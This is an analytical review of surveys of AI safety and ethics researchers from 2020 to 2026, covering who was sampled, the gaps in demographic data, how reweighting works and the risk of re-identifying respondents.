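| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Answers tripled between the first two surveys, which were only nine months apart, and then fell slightly, but this may not reflect a change in worry. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, changing the question moved the same people's median by ten points, so a real change of that size between 2021 and 2026 would be impossible to detect. The 2026 question also adds causes other than AI, which should raise the answers, and a deadline, which should lower them. In 2020, a 50-year deadline halved the median to 5%.

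The AGI figures are also hard to compare. In early 2024 most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years, as Berg and colleagues reported, and in 2026 most Summit guests put the even-odds date after 2030. Despite this apparent stability, forecasts could have moved by decades between the two surveys without showing up, because AE Studio left AGI undefined and asked only for agreement or disagreement. A researcher who expected AGI in 2031 and one who expected it in 2080 could have given the same answer.

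### Recruiting through a broader conference

The IASEAI conference brings together people who study AI safety and people who study AI ethics, two communities that often work apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one field, "AI Safety & Ethics", and examines how its members regard human research. Human research here means collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Much work on harm from AI instead relies on automated benchmarks or on language models that simulate users.

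Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17. They contacted people in a database of conference attendees who had at least one published paper or a senior position at a relevant organisation. They also recruited openly on social media and searched Google Scholar for authors of influential papers, especially in areas with few respondents. To find more philosophers, for example, they wrote to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines*. No participants were paid. The team doesn't report how many people it contacted or how many respondents it recruited by each method.

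Respondents qualified if they said they worked on research relevant to AI safety and ethics. The team chose this loose rule to include independent researchers, governance staff who don't publish, and people who feel excluded by narrower definitions of AI safety. As a safeguard, it looked at each person's stated focus and any professional email address.

The form also had two attention checks, questions meant to catch people who click through without reading. The team removed only respondents who failed both. If each check had five possible answers and one was correct, about 36% of people clicking at random would pass at least one check and stay in. The respondents were unpaid experts, so probably few of them clicked at random.

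Each respondent chose one of four primary areas:

- *Technical* covers training and evaluating models, alignment, interpretability and proofs.
- *Sociotechnical* covers psychology, the study of how people use computers, social science, and empirical work on ethics and fairness.
- *Governance* covers policy, law and economics.
- *Normative* covers philosophy, ethical theory and conceptual work.

The boundaries are soft, since 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

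| Background | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Primary area | Technical 32, sociotechnical 26, governance 25, normative 10 |
| Region of work | North America 44, Europe 41, elsewhere 8 |
| Education | Completed PhD 41, current PhD students 22, other degrees 30 |
| Sector | Academic staff 39, students 27, nonprofits 18, industry 7, government 2 |
| Years of research experience | One or two 31, three to five 32, six to nine 24, ten or more 6 |

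The balance between the four areas partly reflects the team's efforts to fill gaps, so it can't show how the field is divided among them. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers are underrepresented relative to their influence.

The paper reports a mean of 4.44 years of experience in AI safety and ethics, but the survey question was about research on "AI or AI-related topics". Someone who had worked on speech recognition for six years and then on safety for one could truthfully have answered seven.

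The published questionnaire asks where people work, but not about their gender, age, ethnicity or where they come from. Bo and colleagues note that they also did not collect details of respondents' political views, which might have influenced their answers. One woman interviewed for the paper, who works in a theoretical research group, avoided human studies partly because she feared colleagues would see them as "woman" research and take her less seriously. Because the survey didn't ask about gender, it can't show whether other women in the field feel the same pressure.

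### Do technical researchers keep to themselves?

Respondents rated how often they collaborated with each of the four areas, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across areas. Bo and colleagues found a significant difference between the groups ($\chi^2=17.12$, p < 0.001) using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Follow-up tests found that technical researchers collaborated less than sociotechnical researchers (Z = −3.57, p = 0.001) and governance researchers (Z = −3.45, p = 0.001). Sociotechnical and governance researchers did not differ significantly.

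The paper describes this as less collaboration than "all other disciplines", which slightly overstates the finding. The team left the ten normative researchers out of the tests because there were so few.

The difference is worth taking seriously however Bo and colleagues combined each person's several ratings, but its size depends on their method, which they don't explain. If each person counted once, the result implies that a randomly chosen sociotechnical researcher would report more collaboration than a randomly chosen technical one about three quarters of the time. If the test treated each person's ratings of the three other areas as separate observations, as GovAI's test did, the figure would be closer to two thirds and the p-value would be too low.

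It is less clear why technical researchers collaborate outside their area less than others do. Bo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "siloing", and some interviewees describe real obstacles, such as not knowing how to find experts in other areas. But the relative sizes of the groups could produce the same pattern. Suppose a field has 70 technical researchers and 30 others, and everyone picks collaborators without regard to area. About 30% of a technical researcher's collaborators would come from outside their area, compared with about 70% for everyone else.

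The sample may also understate the gap, because technical researchers who attend an interdisciplinary conference and answer a survey about human research are probably more open to other disciplines than those who don't.

The other main finding concerns how much people value human research. Respondents considered four possible harms from AI and rated several ways of studying each one, some involving people and some not. For human extinction, the options included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems and running computational tests for misaligned values. A statistical model then estimated how much more useful people found the methods that involve humans. Adding up its coefficients gives the following gaps, in points on the five-point scale:

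| Scenario | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased AI decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Loss of linguistic diversity | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers were consistently less keen on human methods than sociotechnical researchers were (by 0.32 points, p = 0.017), but they still preferred these methods for studying biased decisions, and rated the two kinds of method about equally for extinction and lost skills. Bo and colleagues write that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" human methods, but the difference in ratings supports that claim only if the sociotechnical researchers are right. All of the research team have run studies with human subjects, which they disclose in the paper.

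Interviewees also gave practical reasons for avoiding such studies. One estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to drop a planned $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI.

### Two routes into the field

The two conferences attract different parts of the field, and the survey questions differed accordingly. The Summit's organisers chose guests for their work on existential risk, and asked about the chance of catastrophe and how to prevent it. One commenter on the Summit results noted that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. IASEAI attracts both groups, and Bo and colleagues asked about methods. Their four scenarios included extinction, hiring decisions and the decline of small languages.

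Even the answers on extinction can't be compared, because the Summit's respondents gave a probability, while Bo and colleagues asked for a risk rating from "very low" to "very high" and told respondents to multiply likelihood by severity. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still rate the risk as high because the outcome would be so bad.

A broader conference can still be unbalanced. One interviewee felt that IASEAI still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts to bring the two communities together "didn't quite work this year". Both events also favour people with the time and funding to travel. Describing the whole field would require combining several conference lists, removing duplicates, and finding people who don't attend conferences.

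### Other surveys fielded in 2026

Forum polls reached more people than either conference, but much less is known about the respondents. CaML ran a first round in June, in which *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked EA Forum readers how far they agreed with seven statements. CaML also put its July polls to a panel of researchers, but the June round had no panel for comparison.

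The comments show that people with the same view could vote differently depending on how they interpreted the statements and the scale. One statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A voter who thought alignment and pretraining were unrelated neither agreed nor disagreed. Tidmarsh replied that this view should count as strong disagreement, since the claim was that pretraining intervention is *required*. Tidmarsh also explained in the comments, after some people had already voted, that full agreement with a prediction meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not".

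Unclear definitions were also a problem in the July round. One commenter told CaML that their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions, and that they would put very little weight on the results. Another voter changed an answer considerably after learning from the comments what a question meant. Woodward agreed to consider making future questions more specific, but warned that longer explanations could make the polls less accessible. The Summit's organisers faced the same choice and used a long definition of AGI, but respondents still argued about how it applied to barbers.

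Surveys of safety researchers include few government officials. *AI and the Future of National Security*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reports a 70-question survey that began on 30 April 2026 and reached many of them. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and nearly a quarter had spent at least 20 years in government. About 47% had experience in the US defence department and 36% in the State Department, and respondents had worked in almost two departments on average. They are national security practitioners, not safety researchers, but they include the kind of people who would have to carry out many of the policies that safety researchers propose.

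In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In AE Studio's 2024 survey of safety researchers, more than 60% favoured "dramatically" slowing AI. That is harder to support than slowing it, so the similar figures don't show that AI researchers support a slowdown nearly as much as safety researchers do.

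## What the surveys together say about who works in the field

Ten surveys since 2020 have collected about 740 responses, mostly from people who work on AI safety, alignment or AI governance. The responses contain little information about the respondents themselves. Figures on gender have been published for only two of the surveys, figures on age or politics for one, and figures on ethnicity for none.

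The table below includes the Summit on Existential Security survey, published as *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. It also includes Severin Field's survey, although most of his respondents worked on machine learning in general. It leaves out the 2026 forum polls and the panel that Saeri and colleagues recruited, which covered AI risk more broadly. "Yes" means the surveyors asked the question and published at least a summary of the answers. "Unpublished" means they asked but published no figures. A dash means the published account shows no such question.

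| Survey | Fielded | Route | Invited | Answered | Gender | Age | Country | Ethnicity | Education | Sector | Experience | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | Aug 2020 | Hand-picked list | 135 | 75 | – | – | – | – | – | Unpublished (employer) | – | – |
| Bensinger's survey | May 2021 | Contacts at organisations | ~117 | 44 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes (employer) | – | – |
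| AI Safety Camp's tools survey | From Mar 2022 | Open link | Unknown | 22 | – | – | – | – | – | On request | On request | – |
| MichaelA and MaxRa (Rethink Priorities) | Oct–Nov 2022 | Hand-picked list | 229 | 107 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Schuett and colleagues (GovAI) | Apr–May 2023 | Hand-picked list | 92 | 51 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| AE Studio | From Feb 2024 | Open link | Unknown | ~125 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes (employer) | Yes | Yes |
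| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Published 2025 | Mainly authors of papers | 1,090 | 111 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues (IAPS) | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | Authors of papers | 515 | 53 | – | – | – | – | Field of expertise only | Yes | Yes | – |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Feb 2026 | Conference guests | Unpublished | 59 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
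| Bo and colleagues | 2026 | Mainly conference attendees | Unpublished | 93 | – | – | Yes (by region) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

### Gender and age

Schuett and colleagues' survey included 32 men and 14 women, and AE Studio's included about 104 men and 12 women. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would differ this much less than 1% of the time. The surveys therefore reached different kinds of people, or women were more willing to answer one survey than the other.

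The difference in gender balance between the GovAI and AE Studio surveys is probably due at least in part to whom they sampled. GovAI picked experts from companies, universities and think tanks, many of them known for governance work, while AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers. Saeri's broader panel, which was 68% men, resembles GovAI's sample more than AE Studio's. Governance may employ a larger share of women than technical research does, but nobody has published a survey that reports figures for the two groups separately.

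Schuett and colleagues' question about gender had four possible answers: "man", "woman", "another gender" and "prefer not to say". Nobody chose "another gender", and five people chose "prefer not to say". Women made up between 27% and 37% of the sample, depending on how many of those five were women.

The evidence on age comes from a single sample. Most of AE Studio's alignment respondents were under 30, while most of the effective altruists in its parallel survey were over 30. The alignment survey's open link on a forum may well have attracted younger people. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 44% of respondents had finished a PhD, which hints at an older group, but a degree is a poor indicator of age.

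### Country, ethnicity and education

Bo and colleagues asked "In which country do you primarily work?" and published the answers by region, with 47% in North America and 44% in Europe. They recruited partly through their own social media accounts, and all of them work at Canadian universities, which may have raised the North American share. Because they grouped the answers, even this survey doesn't show how many respondents work in the United States, and neither do the others.

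The figures also record where researchers work rather than where they come from, so a Brazilian who works in Toronto counts as North American. They therefore can't show how international the researchers are. There are no figures on ethnicity. Bo and colleagues describe their sample as skewed towards "WEIRD" contexts (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), but that label describes societies and gives no information about ethnicity.

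Two surveys asked about respondents' backgrounds, but one measured level of education and the other area of expertise. Bo and colleagues asked for the highest level of education, and 68% had a PhD or were studying for one. They grouped current undergraduates with people who had completed a bachelor's degree. O'Brien and colleagues asked for a "primary area of expertise", and 84% of those who answered named machine learning, computer science or engineering. Someone who studied physics and later moved into machine learning would probably be counted in that 84%.

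Neither question shows what people studied. AE Studio asked for opinions on whether alignment researchers *need* a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering, but its write-up has no figures on how many respondents had one. No published survey has tested the common belief that the field consists mainly of people trained in computer science and mathematics, though it may be right.

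### Sector, seniority and politics

More surveyors asked about sector or employer than about anything else, and the results on this question vary the most. Academics were 25% of the sample in GovAI's survey, about half in the IAPS survey and 71% in the survey by Bo and colleagues. Industry's shares were about half, over a quarter and 8%, respectively. The shares differ because each team invited different groups of people.

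The answer options differed too. Schuett and colleagues let people tick several sectors, and separated companies that build advanced AI from other technology companies. Of the three surveys, only O'Brien and colleagues' offered "independent researcher" as an option. Bo and colleagues explicitly welcomed researchers with no institution, but their sector question had only five options (industry, government, nonprofit, student and academic staff), so those researchers had to choose one that didn't fit. Independent researchers could therefore make up a sizeable part of the field but barely show up in its survey results.

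The three surveys all found few government employees, with a total of three among the 187 people who answered the question. This probably reflects whom the surveys reached, since IST found many officials with experience of AI policy when it sought them out.

Figures for experience depend even more on how the question is worded. In AE Studio's sample, 40% had at least two years of experience, counting only years in alignment. The share was 85% in the sample of Bo and colleagues, which counted any research on AI. O'Brien and colleagues accepted years in any main field.

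An invented researcher shows how much this matters. She was born in Brazil and took a first degree in physics. She then spent eight years on machine translation in London, four of them on a PhD, and has now worked on alignment for one year on a personal grant. Four of the surveys would have recorded her like this:

| Survey | What her answers would show |
|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | A woman who works in an "other" sector |
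| AE Studio | A woman with one year in alignment, plus her age and politics |
| O'Brien and colleagues | An independent researcher with 5–10 years in machine learning |
| Bo and colleagues | A person with a PhD and nine years' experience who works in Europe, in a sector that doesn't fit |

She is a newcomer in the second row and a veteran in the last two. None of the rows contains Brazil or physics.

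Job titles are another measure of seniority, besides years of experience. Of the 93 people who answered Bo and colleagues' survey, 69 described their role as researcher, six as director and four as manager. Directors and managers made up 11%, while 18% of AE Studio's respondents said they led or helped to lead an organisation. The difference may only be due to wording, since someone who leads a small group may still call themselves a researcher.

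As with age, the only data on politics come from AE Studio's survey. About 55% of its alignment respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and four of 124 called themselves conservative. Among its effective altruists, about 80% called themselves progressive to some extent. If the sample had been random, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of conservatives in the field would run from 1% to 8%, so they would be rare even at the upper end. But the sample came from one forum and its sister site, and conservatives who work in government or at companies may not read either. Words such as "progressive" also mean different things in different countries, and where respondents lived isn't given in the write-up.

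### Why the samples can't simply be added together

Many of the samples are small, but combining them can be misleading. Adding the gender counts from the GovAI and AE Studio surveys gives 26 women among 162 men and women, or 16%. This figure is an average of the two results, weighted by how many people answered each survey, so it describes neither the experts on GovAI's list nor the people who saw AE Studio's link. If twice as many people had answered GovAI's survey, with the same gender split, the combined figure would have been 19%, with no change in the field.

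The 740 sets of answers also probably come from fewer than 740 people, because the invitation lists overlap. Most surveyors promised anonymity, so nobody can find the duplicates. Schuett and colleagues collected names and opinions on separate forms so that the two could not be matched. Counting a person twice makes a sample look larger than it is and its confidence interval too narrow.

The surveys recruit people in different ways, but the resulting biases do not cancel out. Hand-picked lists favour people the surveyors know, open links favour forum readers, author lists favour academics, and conferences favour people who can travel. All four tend to miss company employees who don't publish, read forums or attend conferences.

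The year of each sample also matters, because the field was a different size in 2020 than in 2026, and MATS's applicant figures suggest that the field's gender balance has been changing.

### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Survey statisticians use the term *post-stratification* for giving more weight to groups that a sample underrepresents. They work out the result within each group, and then combine the results using each group's share of the *population* instead of its share of the sample. If $W_h$ is the population share of group $h$ and $\hat p_h$ is the result among respondents in that group, the estimate is

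$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

MATS reported that women were 1 in 13 of its mentors and 1 in 5 of its scholars in winter 2023–24. Suppose the same ratios hold for the field's senior people and newcomers, and a survey gets responses from 130 people in each group. Women would then be 10 of the senior respondents and 26 of the newcomers, which is 36 of all 260 respondents, or about 14%.

But seniors are half of this sample and, suppose, only 20% of the field. Each senior answer should then count for 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of a person, and each newcomer's answer for 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 10 senior women now count as 4 and the 26 newcomers as 41.6, which makes 45.6 out of 260. The same sum in terms of the formula is

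$$0.2\times\tfrac{1}{13}+0.8\times\tfrac{1}{5}\approx 17.5\%$$

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now depends on half of the respondents. It is only about as reliable as an estimate from a random sample of 180 people.

The more serious difficulty is the figure of 20%, which did not come from the sample. Other values give other answers:

| Seniors' share of the field | Women's share of the field |
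|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 100% | 8% |

Even if the gender ratios among seniors and newcomers are exactly right, a surveyor who doesn't know the relative sizes of the two groups can conclude only that women make up between 8% and 20% of the field.

None of the ten surveys reports that split. One could count anyone with at least two years' experience as senior and take the senior share from an existing sample. The estimated share of women would then be about 15% using AE Studio's 40%, but below 10% using the 85% from Bo and colleagues. Most of that difference may come from how the two questions defined experience. Both figures are also shares of a sample, so they have the same problem that post-stratification is supposed to solve. The estimate by Rocket and colleagues of about 500 technical safety researchers doesn't help either, because the formula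 uses proportions of the total, not the total itself.

Someone could obtain the proportions without a survey, for instance by collecting job titles and start dates from the staff pages of every known organisation. Independent researchers would be hard to count this way, as would safety staff at companies that don't list their employees. Still, a reasonably complete count would make the existing samples more useful.

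Even weighting responses by each group's exact share of the field would not remove nonresponse bias within the groups. If women made up 20% of newcomers but were only two thirds as likely to answer as men who were new to the field, they would make up 14% of the newcomers who responded. Giving newcomers more weight would carry that error into the overall result.

### Why surveyors leave these questions out

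Most of the ten teams wanted to know what experts think, and asking about age doesn't help with that unless the surveyor plans to compare age groups. Each extra question also takes time from busy, unpaid respondents.

Making background questions optional, or putting them last, protects a survey's main results but makes its description of the respondents less complete. O'Brien and colleagues did both, and 10 of their 53 respondents left the background questions blank. Among those who answered, 84% had expertise in machine learning or computer science. The share among all respondents would be 87% if all ten had that expertise and 68% if none did. Putting the questions last works well only if people finish the survey. Nearly everyone did in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, but about a fifth of Field's respondents did not.

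European data-protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin and political opinions. A university or think tank that wants to ask about either therefore has more paperwork to do, and the answers may not bear on its research question.

### How a few answers can identify someone

In a small field, a few background facts can identify a survey respondent even without a name. Five background questions with four options each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, several times the number of people who have answered any of these surveys, so many respondents will be the only one with their combination.

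The paper by Bo and colleagues lists its 17 interviewees without names, but gives each person's research area, years of experience, sector, role and region. Thirteen of them have a combination that nobody else on the list shares. A colleague who knew that one of these people had taken part could probably find the right row, although the combination alone does not identify anyone, because many people outside the study may fit the same description. Without research area and years of experience, only three interviewees would have a unique combination. For the 93 survey respondents, the paper gives each attribute in a separate table, which makes it much harder to link one person's answers.

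The problem was more serious for Schuett and colleagues because 33 of their 51 respondents agreed to be named. Only one respondent ticked "consulting firm". If the team had published each person's ratings alongside their sector, anyone who knew who that respondent was could have seen all of that person's ratings. The team avoided this by withholding the demographic data, as it had told respondents it would.

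AE Studio released its anonymised survey answers with one row per respondent, so how easily someone could be identified depends on how much detail remains in each row.

Surveyors who publish only totals and averages can still expose people through small groups. The usual safeguard is to *suppress* (leave blank) any figure based on fewer than a set number of people, such as five. Suppose that a survey has these respondents, and that the surveyor publishes the average estimate of existential risk for each group:

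| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Universities | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| All | 24 | 7 | 31 |

The "average" for women at companies is one woman's own answer, so the surveyor leaves it blank. But if the published average is 22% for all seven women and 19% for the six at universities, a reader can recover the missing number:

$$7\times22-6\times19=40$$

Her estimate was 40%. To keep it private, the surveyor also has to hide the average for women at universities. Readers could still calculate her estimate from the companies row, so the surveyor has to hide the average for men at companies too. That average could in turn be calculated from the one for men at universities, so the surveyor hides both. Only the averages in the "All" row and column remain. Statisticians call hiding these additional averages *complementary suppression*.

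Merging categories before publication, as GovAI did with think tanks and nonprofits, usually loses less information than withholding results for groups below a minimum size. Both methods remove detail about the smallest groups. A minimum of five respondents would hide the separate opinions of the four conservatives in AE Studio's survey and of the few government employees in any of these samples.
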